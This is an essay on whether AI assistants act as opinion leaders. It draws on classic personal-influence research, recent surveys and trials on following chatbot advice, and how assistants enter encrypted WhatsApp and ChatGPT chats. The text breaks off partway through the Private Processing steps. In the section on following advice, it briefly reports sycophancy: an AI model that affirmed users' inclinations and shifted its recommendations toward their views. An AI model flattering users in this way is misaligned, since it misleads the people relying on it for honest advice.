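# AI assistants as opinion leaders in private trust networks

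## How opinions pass between people who trust each other

An opinion leader is someone whom others in their circle ask for advice on a subject and who influences their views on it. The idea comes from American sociology of the 1940s. Researchers studying an election found that voters credited other people with changing their minds about as often as they credited radio or newspapers. Most opinion leaders hold no office and have no public following. One might be a sister who knows about schools or a colleague who reads the financial pages. They influence others through a private trust network, the small set of people someone confides in and takes advice from, such as family, close friends and members of their group chats.

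AI assistants (general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI) now answer many of the questions that people used to take to a sister or colleague. Whether an assistant can take over the role of an opinion leader depends on what opinion leaders do. Sociologists have studied human opinion leaders for more than eighty years, and several of their best-known results have had to be revised.

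### The 1940 voters and the two-step flow

In May 1940, a team led by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld began interviewing residents of Erie County, Ohio, about that year's presidential election. *The People's Choice* (1944), by Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, reports the results. The team wanted to know how people make up their minds during a campaign, which a single poll cannot show, so they interviewed the same voters repeatedly. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), they drew four matched samples of 600 from about 3,000 residents and interviewed one sample every month until just after the vote, seven times in all. They interviewed each of the other three samples only once more, to check whether repeated questioning was changing people's votes, and found that it made little difference.

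The campaign affected Erie County voters in different ways, contrary to the earlier view that propaganda affected everyone in an audience directly and in much the same way. About half had settled on a party by May and stayed with it, and the campaign mostly gave them arguments for staying, an effect the researchers called reinforcement. About 14% came round during the campaign to the side their background already favoured (activation). Only about 8% switched from one party to the other (conversion). Economic standing, religion and living in town or country predicted much of the vote on their own. Of the people with the most Republican backgrounds, 74% voted Republican, compared with 17% of those with the least Republican backgrounds.

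Attention to the campaign was also uneven. In its last twelve days, barely half the respondents had heard a political talk on the radio and about half had read a front-page campaign story, and these were largely the same people. Lazarsfeld and his co-authors wrote of the other respondents that the flood of material "did not even get their feet wet."

Voters who did change their minds often pointed to somebody they had talked to. Elihu Katz, Lazarsfeld's student and later co-author, recalls in his memoir *His Master's Voice* (2022) that this surprised the team. They began to suspect that influential people followed the news more closely than the people they influenced. This led to the two-step flow hypothesis, that ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to the people around them. The hypothesis was a guess made after the event. The interviewers had found opinion leaders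 by asking people about themselves, and nobody had asked the other person in the conversation whether it had happened that way.

### Who leads, and on what

To test the guess, researchers had to find both people in a conversation, and a magazine publisher paid for the work. Kollár (2015) recounts in *Decatur* that Macfadden Publications owned *True Story*, a magazine for working-class women that advertisers neglected because its readers had little to spend. If every social class had its own opinion leaders, and if those leaders read magazines, an advertisement in *True Story* would reach well beyond the women who bought it. Macfadden paid $20,000 and asked only that the study be limited to women. The publisher therefore had a stake in one particular answer, although the design gave the study a fair chance of finding a different one.

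The researchers chose Decatur, Illinois, from 28 Midwestern towns after comparing the most likely candidates on 36 social indicators. They studied 718 women in three waves of fieldwork in June, August and December 1945, asking about household shopping, fashion, public affairs and films. A woman counted as an opinion leader on a subject if she reported in two interviews that someone had recently asked her advice about it, or if she reported this once and also thought she was asked more often than other women. Interviewers then traced the people the women had named as giving or receiving advice. Katz and Lazarsfeld published the findings in *Personal Influence* only in 1955, largely because of a quarrel with the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had run the fieldwork. Part of the quarrel was over whether influence passed between peers, as Lazarsfeld expected, or came from above, as Mills thought.

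The evidence favoured Lazarsfeld, at least on shopping. Opinion leaders made up 27% of high-status women, 24% of those in the middle and 21% of those with low status, so leadership hardly depended on status. The researchers could compare the status of 66 shopping leaders with that of their followers, and two-thirds of these leaders were at the same level as their followers. When advice passed between levels, it went up as often as down and seldom moved more than one level. Katz and Lazarsfeld's explanation was that a woman who wants advice about groceries looks for somebody with the same budget problems.

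Opinion leaders resemble the people who follow them, mostly because advice is useful when the adviser's circumstances are close to one's own. People also spend their time with others like themselves. The need for similar circumstances also explains why a leader's authority is limited to particular subjects. In Decatur, wives with large families were the most likely to lead on shopping, while young women led older ones on fashion and husbands influenced wives on politics. The sociologist Robert Merton called people whose influence covers only one field "monomorphic" and people whom others consult about many things "polymorphic". Most of the leaders in Decatur were monomorphic.

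Katz (1957), in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, compared several such studies and judged that they had largely supported the hypothesis and considerably refined it. He traced opinion leaders' influence to who they are, what they know and whom they know.

"Who one is" refers to the values a person embodies for those who look to them. In Decatur, a young woman influenced others on fashion partly because she was young. "What one knows" is competence, or a reputation for it. Among wives with two or more children, 38% were shopping leaders, compared with 23% of wives with smaller families and 16% of older married women. The obvious difference is daily practice at running a household. "Whom one knows" is a person's place in the network. The women with the widest social contacts were about two and a half times as likely to be shopping leaders as the least sociable, and this held at every stage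 of life. Contacts outside the circle also matter because they bring in news the circle lacks.

Because leaders and followers are so alike, most of what passes between them confirms what both already think. A Republican farmer in Erie County who asked a neighbour about Willkie was probably asking another Republican farmer. Lowery and De Fleur report that when people close to each other disagreed, the most common result was delay. Voters whose families leaned the other way put off deciding, and family differences delayed them more than any other source of conflicting pressure. Personal influence can also keep people from changing their minds, so the rarity of conversion doesn't show that this influence is weak. A survey that counts changes of mind won't measure this effect. Katz notes that opinion leaders can also lead the resistance to a new idea.

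His memoir lists further amendments. Not everyone belongs to a network of conversation. People who influence others on one occasion take advice on the next, so "leader" and "follower" are better understood as temporary roles than as types of person. Two steps are probably too few, since leaders have advisers of their own. Some later scholars, however, have argued for a one-step flow, in which tailored media reach each person directly. Decisions also come in stages, and different sources matter at each.

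### Influence or a common cause

When researchers ask people who influenced them, the answers depend on memory and candour. In the mid-1950s Katz, James Coleman and Herbert Menzel were able to use records instead, when the drug company Pfizer asked their group at Columbia University how doctors adopt new medicines. They followed tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953, through four small cities in Illinois. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed their practice with and up to three they went to for advice. The team then searched pharmacy files for the date of each general practitioner's first prescription, and obtained records for 125 of them.

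The results, published in 1966 as *Medical Innovation*, seemed to show doctors influencing one another. Doctors whom many colleagues named were the earliest to adopt. Pairs of doctors who knew each other adopted closer together in time than chance would predict. Among doctors whom at least one colleague named as a friend, adoption began slowly and then sped up, as a contagion does, but isolated doctors did not show this pattern. For decades the study was standard evidence that new practices spread from person to person.

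In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalyzed the tetracycline data because they worried that two colleagues who adopted a drug in the same month might have been visited by the same salesman, rather than one having persuaded the other. They quote Max Weber's illustration of people on a street all opening their umbrellas at once when it starts to rain. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, marketed it heavily. It budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, about two a week, along with extensive journal advertising and visits from its sales force. The drug was a modest improvement on familiar ones, had fewer side effects and cost patients the same, so a doctor had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion.

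To separate the two explanations they modelled the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would do so in a given month:

P(doctor *i* adopts in month *t*) = F(α·x + β·Σ w·y)

x stands for the doctor's own characteristics, such as age and the number of journals received. The sum runs over the other doctors. For each colleague, y is 1 if that colleague had already adopted by the month before and 0 if not, and w is the colleague's weight for doctor *i*. F turns the total into a probability. β therefore measures contagion. Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated it with four different measures of exposure to colleagues, first without advertising and then with it added to x. They measured advertising by counting pages in three medical magazines, and assumed that the effect of each month's pages faded by a quarter every month.

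Without advertising in the model, contagion was significant on all four measures, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest exposure to adopters as for a doctor with none. With advertising included, none of the four estimates differed reliably from zero. Lederle's marketing predicted adoption in every model that included it, and a model with marketing but no contagion fitted the data about as well as models with both.

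This means the study cannot serve as proof of contagion, but it does not show that colleagues had no effect. The measures of exposure to colleagues rose almost in step with Lederle's advertising (correlations between 0.68 and 0.80), which makes their effects hard to separate with any statistical method. The advertising figure was also the same for every doctor in a given month, so its estimated effect could include the effects of other things that grew over the same period. The doctors' own accounts suggest that salesmen and colleagues mattered at different stages. When asked where they first heard of tetracycline, 52% named a salesman and 10% a colleague. When asked for their last source before adopting it, 28% named a colleague, more than named any other source, and only 5% a salesman. However, more doctors said that salesmen had influenced them most (38%) than said colleagues had (20%).

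Van den Bulte himself later found, with Iyengar and Valente, that adoption passed between people who knew each other even after they controlled for marketing (*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, 2011). The strength of this influence depended on how heavily the earlier adopter used the product and on whether the person being influenced thought of themselves as an opinion leader. Personal influence is therefore real, but a claim about it needs a comparison that accounts for what everyone in the circle was hearing anyway. Experiments avoid this problem when they deliver a message to one member of a household at random and then measure the others.

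### Strong ties, weak ties and thresholds

How far an opinion spreads depends on the kind of relationship it passes through. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. Family and close friends are strong ties, and acquaintances are weak ones. Weak ties are useful for carrying news because acquaintances move in different circles and hear different things. Close friends tend to hear the same news. If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla have probably met, and whatever one of the three knows, the others soon hear. Granovetter reported that among professionals who had found a job through a personal contact, only 17% had been seeing that contact often, while the rest had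 seen them occasionally or rarely.

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions from complex ones. A simple contagion, such as a cold, a rumour or news of a job, needs only one contact to spread. A complex contagion, such as a change of mind about a vaccine or a religion, needs several. People wait until they have heard the idea from a number of others, because acting on it is risky or demanding, or because it seems more credible when more people believe it. Acquaintances in distant circles spread simple contagions quickly but complex ones poorly, since a lone acquaintance is only one source. Tight clusters spread complex contagions better because friends who know each other can all make the same case.

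Centola later tested this by randomly assigning 1,528 people in an online health community to either clustered or randomly wired networks, with the same number of contacts for everyone. About 54% of people in the clustered networks signed up for a health forum, compared with 38% in the randomly wired ones. Signing up for a forum is a much smaller step than adopting a political or moral conviction, but convictions would probably need even more confirmation from others. Families and close groups of friends are clustered in this way, so they are slow to take up a new view but settle on it quickly once a few members have accepted it.

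Marketers took the two-step flow to mean that if they persuaded a few influential people, the rest would follow. Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds tested this by simulation in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007). In their artificial populations, each person adopts an idea once the share of adopters among the people who influence them passes a threshold, whereas in opinion equations views move gradually toward one another. They called the 10% who influenced the most others "influentials", and compared how far an idea spread from a single influential with how far it spread from a single ordinary person. Under most of the conditions they tried, influentials set off somewhat larger cascades, but the advantage was modest and often smaller than the difference in the number of people they influenced directly. Large cascades required a critical mass of easily influenced people,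 which Watts and Dodds compared to the way a forest fire's size depends more on how dry the woods are than on the spark.

The simulations modeled cascades through a whole population, so their result mostly doesn't apply to the opinion leaders of Decatur. The simulated influentials stood out by the number of people they reached. They had no special competence, and nobody sought them out. A woman whom three friends consult about schools may matter a great deal to those friends without ever starting a trend. The simulations do undermine the inference that, because people take advice from those they trust, whoever wins over the advisers wins over the public. That inference needs its own evidence, which the early studies did not supply.

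### Why private chats suit this kind of influence

Much of the kind of talk that Lazarsfeld's interviewers asked about now takes place on messaging apps. A good part of it is end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the devices of the people in a conversation can unscramble the messages. The company that runs the app cannot read them, although it may still know who wrote to whom and when. Anyone in the chat can also show a message to somebody else. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016. Telegram, which many people believe is equally private, leaves it off in ordinary chats and does not offer it in groups.

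The older research helps explain why messaging apps suit personal influence. A chat usually begins with a phone number, so most of a person's contacts there are people they know, and a family group brings several strong ties together in the same conversation, as complex contagion requires. A forwarded article arrives under the name of the relative who sent it, often without its original source. Privacy also helps. Augusto Valeriani and Cristian Vaccari surveyed internet users in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom for *Political Talk on Mobile Instant Messaging Services* (2018) and found that those who held back their political views on social media were more likely to discuss politics on messaging apps. The link was strongest in Germany, where Valeriani and Vaccari thought history had made people more careful about surveillance. These results are consistent with caution driving people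 into private chats, though a survey can't show that it did.

It is less certain whether the talk changes anyone's mind. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* reports an experiment in which Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid a random group of WhatsApp users to stop opening images, videos and audio there for three weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The participants came across fewer of the false rumours circulating at the time, but they were no better at telling true from false, and their political attitudes barely changed. An effect would have been hard to find in three weeks late in a bitter campaign, when most opinions were long settled, and participants could still read and write text. Even so, the result is close to Lazarsfeld's finding in 1940 that people who trust one another share plenty of political material but few of them change their views.

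## Whether an AI assistant is an opinion leader

Researchers can apply the tests from Decatur and the tetracycline study to AI assistants by finding out how many people ask one for advice, whether they would name it among the advisers they rely on, and whether they do what it suggests. There is good evidence that people ask assistants for advice, especially about health. Researchers know much less about how people rank an assistant against a sister or a friend, and the evidence that people follow its advice is mostly self-reported.

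An AI assistant cannot be an opinion leader under a strict definition. Stehr, Rössler and colleagues (2015) note in *Parasocial Opinion Leadership* that Katz and Lazarsfeld excluded even celebrities, because celebrities do not usually belong to the networks in which people advise each other. An assistant doesn't belong to them either. It may still perform an opinion leader's two functions, which Stehr and colleagues describe as passing on what the media report and evaluating it for people who are unsure what to make of it. They consider evaluation the more important function.

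### Who asks, and about what

Researchers have to ask users whether they value a chatbot's advice, because the chatbot's own statement that they do would be worthless as evidence. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026*. About four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information, and 13% used them to get news. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (ABC News, 2026) reports from the same survey that 20% used chatbots for medical advice and 20% for information on diet and fitness. It also describes a poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 29% of Americans said they turned to AI at least monthly for health information or advice, up from 17% in 2024. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of users regularly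 ask for advice on personal matters more broadly.

Fewer people ask about politics. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults ahead of the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Three weeks later, Pew asked only about current use. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information.

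A local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), describes what these users wanted. About 76% looked for candidates' positions, 40% wanted suggestions about how to decide whom to vote for (about 3% of all adults), and 40% asked about practical matters such as registration and polling places. Only part of this use counts as asking for advice, since looking up a polling place in a directory doesn't make the directory an opinion leader.

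Perhaps most importantly, 71% used chatbots to check things they had heard or read elsewhere. When someone hears a claim about a candidate from an uncle and asks an assistant whether it is true, the assistant does the judging, which Stehr and colleagues regard as the more important part of an opinion leader's role. An assistant could therefore affect how a family talks about politics even if nobody in the family first heard the news from it.

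### How far people trust it

In general surveys, trust in AI is low. The Reuters Institute's yearly *Digital News Report* (2026) drew on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette reports that a fifth of respondents said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general. In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbot answers. Weekly use of chatbots for news has still grown, from 7% to 10% of respondents, though The Decoder reports that only 1% called them their main source.

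These averages include many people who rarely or never use a chatbot. Regular users may trust chatbots more, but they also have doubts. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information at least sometimes. Users may tolerate errors they think they can spot. In the KFF poll, 56% of those who used AI for health information were confident they could tell what was true.

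An opinion leader competes with other people the user knows, so an assistant should be compared with those people rather than with the news. A better survey would copy the tetracycline study by asking people to name the three advisers they turn to about their health, work or vote, and would accept an assistant as an answer. The large polls ask about AI separately, so they can't show whether a person consults it before a friend, after one or when no friend is available.

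Experiments have come closer to comparing AI assistants with friends, but the human advice came from strangers. In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI-written advice on well-being with top-voted Reddit replies. They ranked the AI's advice higher overall and on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek such advice again.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, set up live conversations instead. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human adviser, and its advice more convincing by a similar margin. (A standard deviation measures how widely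 answers are spread, and 0.9 is a large difference.)

Part of this gap reflects effort. The human advisers wrote about 65 words per conversation and the AI wrote 525, and the AI explained its recommendations far more often. A friend who knows the person's finances would presumably do better than a stranger who writes a brief reply. Agreement may also have raised the AI's trust ratings. The AI affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and participants found both kinds of adviser less manipulative when the adviser agreed with them.

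### Whether people follow the advice

The fullest evidence on whether people follow an AI assistant's advice comes from a randomised trial of 2,302 people in the UK. Luettgau and colleagues ran the trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers varied the assistant's safety instructions, whether it aimed for advice that people could act on, and whether it received the participant's personal details. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the assistant's advice.

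The figure was also high in the control group, at 59.5%. Conversations about hobbies contained advice too, so the comparison shows that people report following a chatbot's advice on personal problems more often than its advice on hobbies. It cannot show how many would have done the same things without a chatbot, or after talking to a friend. Someone the assistant told to exercise more may already have planned to. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have overreported following the advice, because they misremembered or gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

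Other results from the trial are harder to dismiss as trivial compliance. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% still reported following the advice, and whether participants followed it did not depend on the stakes of the suggested action. Participants were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This is only a correlation, but it matters because an adviser who merely repeats what people already intend is not leading them. Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies.

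People do not accept everything an assistant tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants adopted moral advice from AI less often when the advice was poorly justified.

Trust in an adviser and influence on a decision need separate measures. *Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024) tested language models in Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the other side. The players elect a Sheriff, who sums up the discussion and recommends how to vote. One score measured how reliable the other players thought the Sheriff was, and another measured how much the Sheriff changed their votes. Few models of that time qualified as opinion leaders. Today's models are much stronger, so the result is dated, but measuring the two separately is still useful.

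Maier and colleagues found a wide gap between how much participants trusted the AI and how much it influenced their donations. Those who consulted the AI chose to donate £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, and further analysis gave weak to moderate support for there being no difference. The amount participants planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave after it.

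The AI's recommendations help explain this. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, its answer was to give the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it named a sum in conversation with participants, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The conversations moved the model's recommendation far from its stand-alone answer but hardly changed the users' views. An assistant that settles near the user's own view has little influence on that view, even though the user trusts it.

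Advice from AI may still change some decisions about money, despite the null result. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. They also cite one by Babin and Chauhan in which people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after it. How much an assistant influences its users probably depends on whether its advice favors a particular direction, and sycophancy (an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user) makes that less likely.

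### Knowledge without a shared life

Katz traced personal influence to what someone knows, who they are and whom they know. An assistant is strong only in knowledge, and it answers at any hour on almost any subject. Most opinion leaders in the Decatur study had influence in one field, and Stehr and colleagues expect the same of television personalities, whose audiences know them for particular topics. An assistant answers the same person's questions about a rash, a pay rise and a ballot measure. If users come to rely on it across all of these, it will be a polymorphic leader, meaning one with influence in several fields, which was rare in Decatur.

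An AI assistant's knowledge is uneven, however. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong shortly before the midterms. Users often can't tell when an answer is wrong. Stehr and colleagues similarly argue that television viewers can't easily check a presenter's expertise, so actual expertise probably matters less to influence than the appearance of it. The shopping leaders of Decatur also drew on daily practice for their advice. An assistant can supply a budget and a week of menus, but it has no experience of living on them.

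An assistant has no age, income or family of its own, so it can resemble the user only by adapting to what the user tells it. In the UK trial, giving the assistant personal details raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. But this kind of likeness is weaker than shared circumstances. A neighbour with the same rent and school run can disagree with someone and remain a credible adviser, because what they have in common does not depend on agreeing.

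People who advise friends or relatives also put their own standing at risk. Someone who recommends a bad dentist to a cousin will hear complaints about it for years, and the cousin knows this when deciding whether to take the advice. An assistant has no standing in the family to lose. The company behind it has a reputation to protect, but one family's bad experience hardly affects that reputation.

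The assistant is weakest on the criterion of whom one knows. It brings in information from outside the user's circle, as Katz found that opinion leaders do, but it has no friends in common with the user. It doesn't know, for example, what other parents at a child's school have decided unless someone tells it. Katz regarded personal relations as channels for information and as sources of social support and pressure to conform. A woman whose sister approves of her plan to leave a church gains an ally at the next family dinner, whereas an assistant's approval gives her only arguments. This difference should matter little when someone mainly needs information, such as a drug's side effects, but a good deal when the people around them will judge the choice.

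### Three accounts of an assistant's influence

Amelia Burke-Garcia, who directs a health communication centre at the research organisation NORC, and the physician Rebecca Soskin Hicks argue in *Introducing “Health Communication AI”* that AI can be an opinion leader in its own right. Opinion leaders, they write, have credibility with their communities because of perceived expertise, trustworthiness and emotional closeness. They argue that social media influencers have this credibility and that AI could acquire it. They cite a Google study in which patient actors and specialist doctors rated a language model above primary care physicians for empathy and honesty in text consultations. They also argue that an AI could answer the millions of people who discuss health online every day, which is more than human health workers can manage.

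They offer a programme for building such systems, and the ratings they cite concern the quality of answers rather than any change in what a community believes or does. In their slides *Health Communication AI as the Newest Form of Opinion Leader* (2024), they explain that influencers lead because they come from the communities they influence. This raises a difficulty for the proposal, because an AI does not come from the community, even if it can learn how people there talk.

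Stehr and colleagues loosen the requirement that an opinion leader belong to the same group as the follower. They study parasocial relationships, one-sided bonds in which the audience feels it knows a media figure. They argue that such a figure is an opinion leader in the full sense for viewers who trust them and rely on them to explain events or take a stand. Their evidence is preliminary and comes from interviews with 24 German television viewers. One man said he had stopped using a drugstore chain because of a journalist's report on how it treated its staff. A woman repeated another journalist's arguments in discussions with other people, so a media figure's influence can spread beyond the viewer.

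An AI assistant fits the model of parasocial opinion leadership better than a television presenter in some respects, since it answers the user and may remember earlier conversations. Stehr and colleagues suggested that ordinary opinion leadership may be the better description where a medium gives the impression of an intimate conversation. Their distinction between parasocial leadership and momentary persuasion is also crucial for AI. Parasocial leadership rests on trust in a particular figure over time, so a figure does not become a leader just by changing someone's mind with a good argument.

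The political communication scholars Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim would probably attribute most of an assistant's influence to the message. In *The One-Step Flow of Communication* (2006), they argued that the two-step flow belonged to an age of mass audiences and strong social groups. As group ties weakened and technology allowed communicators to target individuals, opinion leaders played a smaller role and were more likely to reinforce people's existing leanings than to change how they saw an issue. On this view, an assistant is a mass medium that tailors its message to each reader. Stehr and colleagues cite older support for the idea, from studies in 1960 and 1976 in which major news, and messages to people with little interest in a topic, went straight from the media to the individual.

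Bennett and Manheim, like Stehr and colleagues, were writing before today's assistants existed, so the predictions below extend their arguments to AI.

| Account | What influence should depend on | Who should change most | What should follow among friends and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opinion leader (Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks) | Credibility with a community, and empathy | People in communities that already trust the assistant | Its advice spreads, as a respected local person's would |
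| Parasocial leader (Stehr and colleagues) | A bond built up over many conversations | Long-term users who feel they know the assistant, especially if they talk to few other people | Users repeat its views as those of a source they trust |
| One-step flow (Bennett and Manheim) | The arguments, and how well they fit the user | Anyone the message suits, including first-time users | Little, since each person receives a version of their own |

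An experiment could separate the last two accounts by giving people identical advice from an assistant they have used for months and from one they have never used. If the familiar assistant persuades them no more than the new one, the relationship adds no influence. The studies so far fit the one-step account slightly better. In the donation experiment, higher trust did not lead to greater change, which is hard to explain if influence depends on credibility alone. In the UK trial, personal details made a small difference within a single conversation. But participants in both studies had only just started using the assistant, so neither study could detect what months of daily use might add.

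## Where assistants enter private chats and who can read what they say

A woman who asks ChatGPT about her father's new medicine and repeats the answer at dinner brings AI advice into her family, although no assistant takes part in the conversation. If she asks Meta AI in the family's WhatsApp group instead, everyone reads the reply and knows that a machine wrote it. Where people use an assistant therefore affects whether their relatives can judge the advice by its source and who outside the family can read the exchange.

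End-to-end encryption prevents the messaging company from reading a conversation between people. This protection doesn't automatically extend to an assistant, because a model on a company's server needs readable text to produce an answer. Within WhatsApp, what Meta can read depends on the AI feature.

### Assistants outside the chat

With a separate app such as ChatGPT or Claude, the user starts the conversation and is the only person who sees the answer. Friends learn that AI was involved only if the user tells them. Someone who writes "I looked into it, and you should get a second opinion" may be passing on an assistant's view as their own.

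The company behind the app can usually read the conversation. Meta's technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes this as normal for server-based AI. A temporary or "incognito" mode may delete a chat afterwards, but in most apps the text still reaches the company in readable form. Meta makes this criticism of other apps in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), which advertises its own alternative, but the criticism is broadly right.

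If the user then pastes ChatGPT's answer into a WhatsApp chat, OpenAI cannot see where it went and WhatsApp cannot tell that an assistant wrote it, so no company observes both the advice and what the user does with it. Users also copy private messages into assistants. A man who pastes his sister's angry message into ChatGPT and asks how to reply has taken her words out of an encrypted chat, probably without her ever knowing.

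An AI companion in its own app works in much the same way, except that some companion apps also message the user first. Other people know only what the user tells them about the conversation, but the company can usually read all of it. Because these conversations can go on for months, the company may end up with a long record of the user's family and friends as well.

Meta can also read ordinary one-to-one chats with Meta AI in WhatsApp, even though they appear beside encrypted conversations. These chats are starting to look more like the encrypted ones. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) reports that in November 2026 users of a test version began to get separate Meta AI conversations in their chat list, each with a name and photo the user chooses.

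### Assistants that answer the whole group

WhatsApp has also let any member of a chat bring in Meta AI by typing "@Meta AI" and a question. Everyone in the chat sees both the question and the answer. The rest of the chat stays encrypted, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, explains that this exchange is not end-to-end encrypted and that Meta may use it to train AI or for other purposes its privacy policy allows.

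Meta AI doesn't read a WhatsApp group's messages in the background, whether or not the setting called Advanced Chat Privacy is on. It receives what somebody in the chat sends to it, by addressing it or by using a feature such as summaries. A viral post has caused confusion by falsely claiming that Meta's AI can read people's private conversations unless they turn the setting on.

WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting, launched in April 2025, makes it harder for members to take material out of a chat. It blocks them from exporting the conversation, stops photos and videos from downloading automatically, and disables some Meta AI features, including mentions of the assistant. It is off by default, and people set it separately for each chat. Any member can normally turn it on or off, although a group's administrator can reserve that power. In a two-person chat, either person can always change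 it, but WhatsApp posts a notice when somebody does.

The setting gives a family some control over Meta AI but little over other AI assistants, because a relative can still take a screenshot or copy a message into one of them.

It is unclear whether people can still summon Meta AI in every group. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) reported in September that some users got no reply when they tagged the assistant. WhatsApp had not confirmed any change.

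In November 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats inside ChatGPT, where up to 20 people could share a conversation with the assistant. Users have to invite friends into OpenAI's own app rather than add the assistant to an existing encrypted chat. The assistant can join in even when nobody has addressed it. Everyone in the group knows that AI is present, but OpenAI can read what members write to each other as well as what they ask the assistant.

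### Help that only one member sees

Other features put AI between the members of a chat without making it visible to all of them. WhatsApp, for example, lets a member who returns to 80 unread messages tap a button to get a summary of them. The other members are not notified, even though the summary is based on what they wrote.

Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) audited the feature for Meta at the security firm NCC Group. According to their report, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, the request sent from the phone contains the text of the selected messages, the senders' display names, and a few details such as the phone's country setting. On Android it also included captions, but neither version sent the pictures, recordings or videos themselves. A second model checks whether the summary complies with Meta's standards before the user sees it.

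A summary can affect opinion without arguing for anything. If three relatives object to a plan and the summary mentions only the loudest objection, the reader will get the wrong idea of where the family stands. Small groups depend heavily on members' impressions of what the others think, so an error about those views could matter more than an error about the outside world.

Writing suggestions work in the opposite direction. A member drafts a message, asks for help with it, and decides whether to send the new version. Recipients see the result under the sender's name and can't tell how much of it the sender wrote. Because the sender approves the wording, this is a weaker form of influence than advice on what to think, at least when the suggestions change only the tone.

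In May 2026 Meta promised that Side Chat would give users private help with any WhatsApp chat, drawing on what the people in it were discussing, without interrupting them. Someone could presumably ask during an argument whether a brother's claim was true, or how to answer him, and he would see only the reply they sent. In July, Sobotka's *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme* (2026) and TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) both described it as a feature in testing that not everybody had.

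The May announcement also introduced Incognito Chat, a one-to-one conversation with Meta AI on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. The user starts the chat, and nobody else sees it. The messages disappear by default, and Meta says it does not save them and cannot read them. Meta suggests using the feature for sensitive questions about health, loans or careers. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports Meta as saying that WhatsApp can still see that someone used the feature.

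Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes analysis of data law, points out that Incognito Chat's design restricts both the assistant's memory and Meta's ability to train on the conversations. The limited memory is a drawback for anyone who wants an adviser that knows them. If influence depends on a bond that grows over months, Incognito Chat is poorly suited to developing it.

### How Private Processing works

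WhatsApp's summaries, writing suggestions and Incognito Chat all run on a system called Private Processing, and Meta has said that Side Chat will too. The system is meant to let a model on Meta's servers work on messages that Meta cannot read. Meta first described it in April 2025, and the white paper describes the current version, in which a request goes through six steps.

1. The phone contacts Meta's credential service and receives an anonymous token. The token later proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp, without revealing whose copy it is.

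2. The phone fetches encryption keys from Fastly, an outside company that delivers web content. If Meta distributed these keys itself, it could give one person a unique key and use it to recognise that person's requests.

3. The phone opens a connection through a relay that Fastly runs. The relay removes the phone's internet address and passes the encrypted traffic to Meta, where a gateway checks the token and chooses a server. Fastly knows the address but cannot read the request, and Meta has to choose the server without knowing who is asking.

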